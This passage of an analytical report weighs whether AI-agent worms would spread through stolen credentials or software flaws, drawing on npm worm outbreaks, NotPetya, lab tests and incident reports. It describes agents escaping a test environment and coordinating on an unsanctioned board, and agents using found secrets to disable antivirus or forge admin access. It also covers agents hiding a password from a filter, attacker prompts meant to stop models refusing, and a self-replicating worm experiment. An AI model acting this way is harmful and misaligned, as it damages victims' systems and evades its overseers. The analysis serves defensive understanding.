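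The spread to packages from so many companies is better evidence that stolen credentials carry a worm from one organisation to another. It is less clear how much of that spread was automatic, because the worms also sent the credentials they used to their operators, and a person could have started some of the new infections by hand.

### What stopped the npm worms

Defenders seem to have stopped these waves mainly by removing infected packages from npm. One removal protects every future user, whereas in 1988 each site had to fix its own machines. The speed of removal matters a great deal. Suppose an infected package has d downloads a minute and stays available for T minutes. If a fraction p of the downloads expose a publishing token, and each token can release k other packages, one infected package leads on average to

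R = d × T × p × k

more. The Tensorlake package had about 12,000 downloads a week, or 1.2 a minute, and researchers detected the infection about 11 minutes after its release. That is time for around 13 downloads. If one download in 100 exposes a token and each token opens five similar packages, R is 13 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.65, and the worm dies out. If the package had stayed up for an hour, R would have been about 3.6.

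Defenders have much less time when the infected package is popular. One of those infected in May had 1.1 million downloads a week, and with the same assumptions R reaches 1 after 11 seconds. The real R must be lower, because many projects ask for a fixed older version of each package, as CISA recommended after the first wave. If nine in ten downloads are of a fixed older version, R falls by 90%, but defenders would still have less than two minutes before it reaches 1.

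Removing a package leaves the stolen credentials valid. CISA told developers to replace all of theirs immediately, which is a lot of work when the worm may have found cloud keys, SSH keys and database logins as well as publishing tokens. According to *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (Berrueta, 2026), the November wave came before npm's deadline for revoking old publishing tokens. Tokens of this kind were therefore still valid after the September clean-up, although this doesn't prove that the attackers used ones they had stolen in September.

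Later versions made it dangerous to revoke a stolen token. Akamai found that the May worm would delete the victim's files if the owner did so, and Mishcon de Reya describes a similar feature in the October malware. A victim therefore has to isolate and clean the machine before revoking the token, and the attacker can keep using the token until then.

npm also offers an alternative to long-lived tokens. Under a system called Trusted Publishing, a package's GitHub repository receives a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so a worm on a developer's laptop has no stored token to steal. But the attackers in the TanStack wave took short-lived credentials from the build system while it was making a release.

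Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports a weakness in Trusted Publishing. Because npm identified each repository by name, an attacker could claim a name that its owner had given up and publish the linked package without stealing any credentials. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom Security researchers reported the problem. Nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the weakness before the fix.

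### When an organisation's border holds

A stolen credential helps a worm spread to another organisation only if a system there, or a service both organisations rely on, accepts it. The 2004 intruder needed accounts at the next institution, whereas an npm worm needs only a token that works at the registry, because the next victim downloads the worm from there.

A shared supplier can infect many organisations at once, but the worm may not spread any further that way. M.E.Doc's customers were infected with NotPetya by an update, but they had no permission to publish M.E.Doc updates, so they couldn't pass the worm on in the same way. On the npm registry, many of the people who install packages also publish them. If a typical package has 2,000 users who install the infected version, and one in 1,000 of them can publish another such package, each infected package leads to two more. A registry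 is therefore more dangerous than an ordinary supplier with the same number of customers.

Stolen cloud keys are usually less likely to carry a worm to another organisation, because a key opens its owner's account and not those of the cloud company's other customers. A key can lead to another organisation if its owner runs systems on that organisation's behalf, as IT service companies do, or stores credentials for publishing software in the account. Reports on the Shai-Hulud waves describe the theft of cloud keys but not a worm copying itself from one company's cloud to another's.

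Linked networks behave more like one large organisation. When two companies merge and let each other's administrators log in, the credential-reachable set can include machines at both, and neither company can work out its own upper limit on spread without the other's access records. Between other organisations, stolen credentials should be fairly unlikely to carry a worm across if partners have few accounts and those accounts can't install programs.

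The barrier between organisations is weakest at companies that write software, because a developer may keep a token for publishing packages on the same machine that installs other people's code. Moving the token to a separate machine would keep the worm from using it to spread, even if the worm infected the first machine. Build systems are harder to fix, since they often download other people's packages and publish the company's own in the same run.

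## The view that AI agents would rely more on stolen credentials

The Shai-Hulud worms searched developers' machines for credentials. Any scripted worm can do this if its author knows what to look for, such as a token in a standard format, but a password in the middle of a meeting note is much harder to find with a script. An AI agent is a language model that plans, uses tools, reads the results and chooses its next step, so it can find the password by reading the note. On this view, a worm run by an agent would find more usable credentials than a scripted worm on the same machines, so it would spread more by logging in and less by exploiting vulnerabilities.

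Google's threat analysts come closest to arguing that AI agents would rely more on stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* quotes them on a shift from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords and similar data from the computer it runs on. The analysts say agents now scan for weak servers, break in and collect the credentials they find. They are describing how attackers gather credentials, so applying this to how a worm would spread is an inference.

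### From a written password to a working login

An infected office PC might hold a handover note in which a departing technician gives a colleague the password for "the backup account". NotPetya would have missed it because it didn't read documents. An agent could recognise the password, infer that the backup servers accept it, and save it if it couldn't reach those servers yet. It might also try this password before a clerk's, because backup accounts tend to have wide access.

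The earlier example of 10,000 machines, in which 1% held an administrator credential valid on 4,000 others, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If each of those machines also holds four less useful credentials, a worm that tries one stolen account per machine, as Gofman thought NotPetya did, picks the right one a fifth of the time. Suppose also that on another 2% of machines, someone has written the same administrator password in a document or script, where only an agent would find it.

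| What the worm does | Machines that yield the credential | Chance with 300 unpatched machines | With 50 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries one stolen account per machine | 0.2% | 45% | 10% | 2% |
| Tries every account it steals | 1% | 95% | 39% | 10% |
| Also reads documents and scripts | 3% | over 99.9% | 78% | 26% |

The agent gains most on a well-patched network. It is about 13 times as likely as the first worm to find the credential with ten unpatched machines, and about twice as likely with 300. Written passwords could also join small clusters of machines into a large one if they raise the average number of access links per machine above 1.

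The 2% figure is only an assumption, and much of the improvement in the table doesn't require AI. A better script could try every account, and EternalGlue's developers had already corrected some of NotPetya's mistakes. An agent adds the ability to use a secret that has no standard format or no label showing where it works.

Choosing credentials well also reduces the number of logins an attacker needs. In one of his models, Powell assumed a 10% chance of detection per login. At that rate, an attacker who needs five logins goes unnoticed 59% of the time, and one who needs 20 goes unnoticed only 12% of the time. So an agent that can tell which of 20 credentials to use has an advantage over a worm that has to try them all. The agents that criminals use today don't seem to use this advantage much. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports Google's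 finding that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

A valid login also needs no exploit code, which might fail. Language models have made unreliable exploits more common. Help Net Security reports that after official patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, came out in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work. The difference in reliability compounds when an attack has to pass through several machines. If an exploit works half the time and a login works 95% of the time, an attack through a chain of five machines succeeds 3% of the time with exploits and 77% of the time with logins.

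Those figures overstate the advantage of stolen credentials over exploits, because an agent can retry a failed exploit chain. With three independent attempts per machine, the chain succeeds 51% of the time. Some stolen credentials will also have expired before the agent tries them.

Unlike scripted worms, agents need credentials to run a capable language model. These models are expensive to run, and a worm can make someone else pay by stealing an API key, a credential that lets a program use an online service at the key owner's expense. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The attacker found an exposed control page for an agent, asked the agent for its key, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits would have cost about $600,000.

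A stolen model key keeps an agent running but doesn't let it log in to the next victim's machines. Defenders could also stop a worm by revoking a key that many copies share, because none of those copies could plan until they found another key.

### Tests on simulated company networks

The security laboratory Irregular found that AI agents used stolen credentials without being told to attack. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the agents worked on a fictional company's network, doing jobs that many businesses already automate. According to TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'*, the agents' instructions did not mention hacking.

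In one scenario, a group of agents had to collect documents from the company's internal wiki. When the wiki refused access to one document, the agents looked through the application's source code and found a secret key that a programmer had left there. An agent used the key to forge a cookie that made the site treat it as an administrator, and then retrieved the document. In another scenario, an agent was downloading files to a backup server when Windows' built-in antivirus program blocked a file that contained malware. The agent searched the scripts on the server, found an administrator's login, and used it to turn off the protection and finish the download.

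In a third scenario, which involved no login, two agents writing social media posts had to include a password from a technical document. When a filter blocked the message, they hid the password in the text.

The first two scenarios are good evidence that agents can recognise a secret and work out its use. The agent had to understand what the application did with the key in the source code, because the key was not a password that could be typed into a login page. A scripted worm could do the same only if its author had known about that application.

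The tests are weaker evidence of how often agents would do this. The behaviour appeared in several runs, which doesn't give a rate. No one asked the agents to hack, but TechRadar reports that many of the prompts encouraged them to persist when they met errors. This is less of a problem here than for predicting how an ordinary office assistant will behave, because a worm's operator would presumably encourage persistence too. Irregular also built the network and put the secrets where an agent could find them.

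A person had a larger part in the test that the security company Darktrace published in November 2026, which Help Net Security describes in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*. Darktrace simulated a company with a Windows domain. It assumed that an attacker had already taken over a developer's machine and copied the developer's credentials for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. The researchers turned off the feature that asks a person to approve the agent's actions.

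An operator then sent the agent nine jobs through shared text files. The agent mapped the network and found a list of employees and a password on a file server that anyone could read. The password's owner was unknown, so the agent generated 190 likely usernames from the employees' names, tested the password with each, and found the account it belonged to. It used that account to find and download a large file.

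None of these steps needed a software flaw. NotPetya could not have used the password because it had no way to match it to an account. Darktrace's agent did the matching without a program written for the purpose. But the operator read each result before writing the next job, so the test doesn't show that the agent would have taken the same steps by itself. Its method was also conspicuous, because up to 189 failed logins under different names from one machine are a familiar warning sign. Darktrace had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

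The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a much longer exercise in which a complete attack on a simulated company network takes 32 steps. It scores models by how many steps they complete. The steps require several different skills, so the score doesn't measure how much a model relies on credentials.

The exercise also has a designed route. If a step requires a stolen login, a model has to steal one to continue, even if it would otherwise have used another method. Success is therefore evidence that a model can use stolen credentials in a long attack. To learn which method a model would choose, the institute would need to offer two ways into the same machine, one through a login and one through a flaw, and record which the model tried first.

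### Credential harvesting by criminals

Real attackers have used agents to collect credentials on a large scale. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's Mandiant investigated an intruder, probably motivated by money, who planned, built and ran a credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The intruder worked from a victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses.

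The person chose the goal and gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. Without further help, the agents then managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed errors and changed their internet addresses. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* says agents also carried out the original break-in, but Biometric Update reports that the intruder deployed them after gaining access. Biometric Update's account seems more likely, because Google's description of the agents' work starts with scanning from inside the victim's cloud.

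This campaign used agents to scan for software flaws, then used the flaws to obtain credentials. The published accounts describe what it collected, but not a series of further break-ins with the stolen logins.

Google also found a server running a system called Recon, which organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. It held instruction files for agents and a directory for their memory. A system like this could give new copies of a worm the passwords that earlier copies had found. The Morris worm was limited because each copy started without the passwords its parent had guessed. The number of machines the secrets came from could be much lower than 23,800, since one badly kept server can hold dozens of secrets.

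Storing and testing credentials doesn't require an agent either. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes Zerofot, an operation that searched the internet for exposed files, extracted the credentials and tried them on the matching services. It collected 2,975 working keys in seven weeks. The operator had used two AI coding agents to build the scanner, which then collected and checked the credentials.

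Another operation, Bissa scanner, had a similar division of labour. Its operator exploited a flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, to harvest credentials in more than 900 successful attacks. An investigator told iTnews that Claude had helped the operator develop and repair the software, while the operation's own tools did the scanning and exploitation (*Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*).

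AI might therefore increase the use of stolen credentials by helping people write better scripted worms. Such a worm would search more widely than NotPetya did, but it would still miss the technician's handover note unless its author had thought of a way to find it.

The security company Symantec captured the instructions for a more independent agent in the summer of 2026. The company's researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers' software connected to it to use a language model for free, and sent the agent's full instructions.

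In these instructions, the attackers told the model to scan for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that generate cryptocurrency for them. In a mode they called "Skynet", it could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) adds that the attackers also told the model to treat reading keys and configuration files as ordinary programming work, so that it would not refuse.

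The agent also had tools for finding more leaked keys and unprotected models. Symantec thought this would let it sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next" (quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*). This is closer to a worm than anything Google described, and stolen credentials are part of the cycle.

Symantec captured only a plan. Its honeypot did not run the attackers' tools, Infosecurity Magazine notes, so nobody saw how the agent would have divided its effort between logins and exploits. The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests, but most were routine probing by others, and Symantec gave no victim count for this agent.

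### Attacks that moved from one system to another

Three other cases are closer to credential chaining. The incident-response company Sygnia investigated an attack on a large organisation's Amazon cloud in which an intruder used AI assistance to go from first access to broad control in about 72 hours. The Hacker News' *Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (2026) quotes Sygnia as saying the attacker "repeatedly leveraged newly acquired credentials" to restart the search for more. Sygnia found familiar cloud techniques and no previously unknown flaws. Human intruders also attack this way, so the case shows AI speeding up an existing method more than introducing a new one.

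The second is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* reports that the operator set the direction while Claude Code scanned for targets, exploited a flaw to get inside, harvested credentials and moved through the network. The exploit came before the stolen credentials, much as it did on networks where NotPetya started from an unpatched machine.

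The third is an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER and calls the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out by itself. Shivam's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes how the agent entered an unpatched server through a known flaw and searched it for keys and passwords. It then opened a storage system that still had its default login, where it found a file of working credentials.

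The agent used what it had collected to reach a second server, which held a database and a program for managing other software's settings. There it went back to exploits, using two old flaws to forge a login and create an administrator account. Its first attempt to use that account failed, but it found the mistake, rewrote its code and logged in 31 seconds later.

Sysdig takes the speed of that repair as evidence that no person was at the keyboard. This seems reasonable for the repair, although someone must have set up the agent and written or approved its goal. Unlike NotPetya, JADEPUFFER could search files for credentials and work out what they were for. But it also used an exploit whenever that was easier, and it had to do some debugging before it could log in with an account it had just made. An agent that can use both stolen credentials and exploits may use more of both.

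The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is harder to classify. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks. Werner writes in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that they escaped their test environment through a software flaw, then entered the target with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in how the platform processed data.

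The agents then gained more privileges and moved across internal systems. An intruder can do that with stolen credentials, further exploits or overly broad permissions, so this outline is not evidence of greater reliance on any of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the attack on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. A shared board could let every agent use a password that one of them had found, making each credential more valuable to the group, but this has not been reported as a finding about the attack.

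The task may also have pushed these agents towards exploits. When a company tests an agent's ability to find flaws, the agent has a reason to look for them even where a password would work. As Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American about recent incidents, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Irregular's agents, by contrast, had routine office tasks and used whatever helped them finish.

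### Harvesting without self-replication

In September 2026 Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Diario TI's *Google detecta agentes de IA capaces de automatizar el robo masivo* describes this statement more narrowly, as being about pipelines that discover and exploit previously unknown flaws. That would explain how the same Google report could also include the six-hour campaign, in which agents did much of the work alone.

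Google's position had changed by November, when it reported that attackers were automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws without human involvement. This is some evidence against the view that agents favour credentials, because Google singled out exploitation as the newly autonomous stage. But Google added that the intrusions still depended on compromised credentials as well as unpatched systems. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly still targeting known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale.

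A harvesting campaign is also not a worm. Its reproduction number is zero, however many credentials it collects, because its software doesn't copy itself from one victim to the next. None of the accounts of the six-hour campaign, Recon or Zerofot describes such copying. An operator who wants to sell keys has little reason to build software that does this, because a central system can test thousands of keys without installing anything on the victims' machines.

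A worm's agent would also have to work without anyone to correct it. Help Net Security describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organisations in June 2026. Claude picked out the most valuable servers and databases, the kind of judgement this view expects of an agent. But in one intrusion it refused to continue after recognising a live system whose owner had apparently not authorised the work, and the operator had to start again and claim to have permission. At an Australian utility, it changed a firewall's settings and the firewall became unreachable. Without an operator, a worm might have stopped when the agent refused to continue, and might have cut off its own access when it changed the firewall.

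How much more AI agents could rely on stolen credentials also depends on what they are compared with. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 83% of the compromises it covers to weaknesses in identity, a category that includes stolen tokens and employees tricked over the phone. Human attackers therefore already depend heavily on credentials in the cloud, and an agent that copied their methods would too. It would rely on credentials far more than WannaCry, which used none, but not much more than an ordinary human intruder.

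The number of credentials is probably growing, because companies that use AI agents have to give those agents their own keys and tokens. The US standards institute NIST recommends issuing such credentials only when an agent needs them, restricting each to its intended recipient and letting it expire as soon as the work is done. Biometric Update reports that NIST warns that a long-lived token doesn't prove who is presenting it.

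Credential expiry would protect best against an agent that reads old documents and scripts, since most of the secrets it found would no longer work. It would do less against an attacker who uses stolen credentials immediately. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports 27 infostealer cases in which attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection.

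## The view that AI agents would rely more on software flaws

On the opposing view, an AI agent would spread mainly by exploiting software flaws, because it could use many more of them than a scripted worm can. WannaCry carried one exploit and NotPetya carried two, and a single Microsoft patch stopped all of them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that patching has been enough to interrupt worms because each worm's author chose a short list of flaws in advance. An agent that can work out an attack from a public security advisory would not be limited to such a list. Short-lived credentials would leave it fewer logins to steal but would not protect unpatched machines.

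An exploit also needs only a flaw on the target, not credentials stored on the infected machine. On most of the systems that Powell studied, a worm relying on stored credentials would have found almost no other machines it could log in to. To stop an exploit, defenders have to patch every machine, whereas they can revoke a stolen credential once.

Human attackers seem to use a limited number of exploits at any one time. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of incidents from almost a hundred contributors, tracked about 1,000 flaws over six years. Once attackers had left a flaw alone for 30 days, they were about half as likely to return to it soon. Verizon's explanation is that attackers can write exploits and maintain the systems that scan for targets for only so many flaws at once. It adds that AI tools could overturn that assumption.

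### Twenty flaws instead of one

In the logistic equation, V becomes the number of machines open to at least one flaw that the agent can use. A machine with three usable flaws counts once, because the worm needs only one of them. If there are N machines and k flaws, and the flaws occur independently on shares p₁ to pₖ of the machines, then

V = N × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)]

The product in the brackets is the chance that a machine has none of the flaws. Suppose each of 20 flaws is present on 3% of machines. Then that chance is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so 46% of machines have at least one flaw. On the 10,000-machine network, V rises from 300 with one flaw to about 4,560 with all 20.

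The worm doesn't necessarily spread faster. If an infected machine makes ten attempts a minute, each trying one flaw on one machine, about 3% of attempts succeed at first, and the early growth rate is still 0.3 a minute. An agent that has to analyze each target could be much slower. If it spent half an hour on each machine and got into 46% of them, the number of infected machines would double about every 46 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for the scripted worm.

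But an agent may need to do the slow work only once per flaw. *NICE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a recipe for recreating a known flaw in a test environment, at an average cost of $0.73. Once someone has checked the recipe, others can run it without the model. Copies of a worm could similarly share finished attacks, and would then spread more like a scripted worm with a long list of exploits.

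### Why flaws cluster

Software flaws tend to occur together, but the 46% figure assumes that a machine with one flaw is no more likely than any other to have a second. One update often fixes several flaws, so a machine that missed Microsoft's March 2017 patch was open to both of NotPetya's exploits. A machine that has stopped receiving updates also keeps any flaws announced afterwards. Verizon counted between 45,000 and 50,000 outdated wireless modems with a management page open to the internet, many at remote sites where they are hard to replace. Mike Wilkes, head of security at the software company Aikido, lists similar weak points in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*: old systems, exceptions to company policy and unmanaged devices at the edge of the network.

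Suppose that 10% of machines are neglected and that each flaw is on 21% of those but only 1% of the rest, so the average is still 3%. With 20 flaws, almost all the neglected machines have at least one, but only 18% of the others do, so 26% of the network is vulnerable. If the flaws occurred only on neglected machines, at most 10% of the network could be vulnerable.

| Flaws the agent can use | Machines open if flaws are independent | If flaws are partly clustered | If only neglected machines have them |
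|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 78% | 46% | 10% |
| 100 | 95% | 67% | 10% |

If flaws partly cluster on the same machines, an agent needs 50 of them to reach as many machines as it would with 20 independent flaws. But some flaws rarely occur on the same device, because a database flaw affects database servers and a printer flaw affects printers. If none of the 20 flaws overlapped, 60% of machines would be open to attack. This variety helps an agent that can attack many kinds of device, but not a worm with one exploit.

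Verizon's data show that old software flaws can remain for years. In 2025, 26% of organisations still had flaws from 2021 that let an attacker gain extra rights on a machine, and 11% had some from 2018. Because Verizon counts flaws by organisation, its totals don't show how strongly the flaws cluster on particular machines.

### Newly announced flaws

Clustering matters much less in the first days after a flaw is announced, because well-run machines are still unpatched too. Verizon measured how quickly organisations fix the flaws listed in an official US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Between 60% and 70% of vulnerable installations were still unfixed a week after a scanner detected them, and in 2025 about 35% were unfixed after four weeks. The share levelled off at around 9%.

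If a flaw affects 5,000 of the 10,000 machines, an agent that attacks within a week of detection would find at least 3,000 of them still vulnerable. After four weeks it would find 1,750, and a worm that came much later would find about 450. WannaCry appeared eight weeks after its patch. Attacking sooner could therefore give an agent a much larger V even if it used only one flaw.

New flaws also refill the pool. Suppose 16 usable flaws appear each year, each on a random 20% of machines, and each machine stays open for 43 days. The average number of open flaws per machine is then

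16 × 0.2 × 43/365 = 0.38

and the share of machines with at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 31%. The 16 and the 43 days come from Verizon, which gives them as the median number of catalogued flaws that an organisation had to patch in 2025 and the median time to finish patching one. The 20% is an assumption, and clustering would lower the result. Patching twice as fast would reduce the share to 17%, but no amount of ordinary patching would use the pool up, because owners are always behind on the latest flaws. A patient worm could wait for the next advisory, much as it could wait for the next administrator's login.

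Attackers already respond to patches by exploiting the flaws they fix. Kutscher reports that at least four groups had probably been exploiting a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before SAP fixed it in April 2025, and that six more exploited it after the fix.

### How well AI agents exploit flaws

Researchers often test agents by asking them to reproduce a known flaw, which means running the vulnerable software and triggering the flaw. According to *FORGE* (2026), a system called CVE-GENIE attempted 841 known flaws and reproduced 51% of them, at an average of $2.77 per attempted flaw, or about $2,300 for the whole set. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Each case cost $4 to $5 on average, including failures, and the most expensive failure cost $31.

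At these prices, money probably won't limit the number of flaws an agent can try. The success rates are harder to apply to a worm. CVE-GENIE failed 110 times because it couldn't set up the vulnerable software, which isn't a problem for an attacker whose victim has already installed it. On the other hand, CVE-GENIE needed the software's source code, which attackers often don't have. Taking control of someone else's machine also requires much more than triggering a flaw in a laboratory.

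Results vary widely between tests. *FORGE* reports that on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best system succeeded 13% of the time when the flaws were publicly known. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an older experiment in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws it was tested on. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the difference probably has more to do with which flaws the researchers chose than with the models. In the example with 20 independent flaws, an agent that could use half of them would have 26% of machines open to it, and one that could use 13% would have about 8%.

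*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 real flaws. They handled simple flaws in software libraries well but consistently failed on services that had several components and required a login. Some flaws work only for a user who has already logged in, so an agent without a credential can't use them.

Newer models do much better on complete attacks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a vulnerable test machine to break into. Each agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract credentials and install a working copy of a language model on the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, compared with 6% for the older Opus 4 and none for GPT-5. Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on one graphics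 processor, also succeeded in 33%.

An attempt succeeded only if the agent completed every step, so the agents must have exploited the flaw at least as often as they succeeded. A copy that succeeds one time in three needs about three vulnerable targets to produce one new copy on average. But Air and colleagues chose targets that each had one of four types of flaw, so their results don't show how many such machines an agent would find in an ordinary company.

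There is also evidence from less artificial settings. OpenAI's test agents got into Hugging Face through software flaws. Guan and colleagues report that their experimental worm used public advisories to exploit three flaws announced after its model's training had ended.

An agent that could find unknown flaws would have targets that no owner could have patched. Verizon notes that AI systems have recently discovered large numbers of new flaws in existing software, and that leading experts were closely watching the results of April 2026. It advises organisations to expect many more patches as a result. Even when a defender finds a flaw, attackers can use the patch to locate it, and most owners will take weeks to install the patch. TechTarget suggests that a worm could spread through known flaws, weak passwords and configuration mistakes without a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

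Defenders can use the same abilities. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for which researchers built systems that automatically found flaws and wrote patches for them. Such systems will reduce the number of flaws attackers can use only if owners install patches faster than they do now. In Verizon's data, organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

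Criminals hadn't used AI in very original ways by October 2025. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware work it examined involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Its data end that month, so they are weak evidence about models released since.

### How intrusions begin and how they continue

The strongest real-world figures for this view concern how attackers first get in. Verizon and Kutscher both found that exploits were the most common way in and that stolen credentials had fallen well behind.

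| First way in | Verizon | Kutscher |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credential | 13% | 9% |
| Stolen credential, one year earlier | 22% | 16% |

The two sources agree closely, but part of the fall in the share of cases involving stolen credentials comes from how they count. Verizon began to count separately the cases where an attacker tricks someone with an invented story, and without that change its figure for stolen credentials would have been 16%. Kutscher likewise separates stolen credentials from voice phishing, in which a caller may persuade a help desk to reset a password. Voice phishing accounted for another 11% of cases.

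The rise in exploits may partly reflect a few large campaigns. Verizon collected more data in bulk that year from publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns, and attackers can use one flaw in a popular product against hundreds of victims. AI probably explains little of the rise. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Above all, getting in is different from lateral movement. An outsider can reach only a company's internet-facing systems and may have no credentials for them, so an exploit is often the natural choice. Inside the network, the attacker can reach many more machines and search them for passwords. Verizon found that credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of breaches but was the first step in only 13%. So in about a quarter of all breaches, the attacker got in another way and used a credential later.

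Kutscher's list of techniques shows the same change of method. Attackers moved between machines through remote-access services, which normally require a login, in 30.6% of investigations. The list of lateral movement techniques has no entry for exploiting such services, and attackers used exploits to gain extra rights in only 1% of cases. In a smaller set of incidents, Verizon puts that last figure at 9%, compared with 20% for copying credentials out of memory. (It also writes that 83% of incidents involved no such exploit, which doesn't match the 9%, but either figure describes a minority.)

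These figures describe human intruders, who have good reasons to prefer stolen logins to exploits. Writing an exploit takes them time, and a failed one can crash the target and alert its owner. An AI agent that could produce exploits for a few dollars might choose differently once inside a network, so the figures are a weaker guide to AI agents than to people.

### Substitution or combination

People who expect agents to rely on credentials can accept most of this evidence and reply that agents would use exploits to get the credentials. Kutscher describes an espionage group that exploited a security device at the edge of a company's network, collected credentials from it and used them to log in to the company's remote-access system. The group then searched for more passwords and moved on to the backup systems. The agents in Air and colleagues' tests also extracted credentials after exploiting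 their first flaw. In these cases, better exploits would lead to more use of stolen credentials.

The reply is partly right in the 10,000-machine example. Suppose again that 1% of machines hold an administrator credential that works on 4,000 machines, and that the worm logs in only where its exploits fail.

| Machines open to an exploit | Chance of finding the credential | Machines entered by login, on average |
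|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 380 |
| 300 | 95% | 3,690 |
| 4,560 | almost 100% | 2,180 |

Raising the number of exploitable machines from 10 to 300 makes logins far more common, because the worm searches more machines and usually finds the credential. Raising it from 300 to 4,560 makes logins less common, because the worm was already likely to find the credential and can now exploit many machines it would otherwise have had to log in to. Exploits and credentials therefore work together on a well-patched network, but exploits start to replace credentials on a badly patched one.

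A count of infections by method can't show which of these is happening. In the last row, about 1,820 machines are vulnerable to an exploit and also accept the credential. A worm that tries exploits first would infect 32% of its victims by login, and one that tries logins first would infect 59% that way, although both infect the same 6,740 machines.

Researchers could test for substitution by running the same agent on two copies of a network with identical accounts, one of which has more exploitable flaws. Exploits are replacing credentials if the agent logs in to fewer machines on the copy with more flaws, but if it logs in to more, the exploits are supplying credentials it couldn't otherwise have reached. They would have to repeat the test at several levels of patching, since the example has opposite results at 300 and 4,560 machines.

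## What an experimental AI-driven worm did with credentials

Guan and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Toronto, ran the most direct test of whether an AI-driven worm would depend on credentials or on software flaws. In each of 15 runs, they released a worm run by a language model on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4.

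The network imitated a small company's. It had 20 Linux servers and workstations, five Linux machines that stood in for computers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), four Windows machines, and four devices such as a printer and a camera. The model was an open-weight one from 2025, meaning anyone can download and run it. It fitted on a single GPU and had no extra training for the task. The worm started each run from one machine, without a map of the network or a list of its weaknesses.

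Because the worm could run its own model, it didn't need a stolen API key. Guan and colleagues kept it from using any keys it found, to show that an AI company couldn't stop such a worm by cutting off access. In the 15 main runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the victim machines. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator logins for the five GPU machines and had it copy itself and install the model there. It started a copy of itself in 30 of 32 attempts and got the model working in 22.

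The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. By comparison, EternalGlue infected all 107 machines on Trafigura's engineering network in 45 minutes or less.

### Why the copies shared passwords

A small language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. As an agent explores a machine, the output of its commands fills that space and pushes out older text, so a password it read on the first day may be gone by the time it reaches the machine that accepts it. Guan and colleagues therefore wrote software that picked out credentials as they appeared, stored them separately and added them back to the model's input later.

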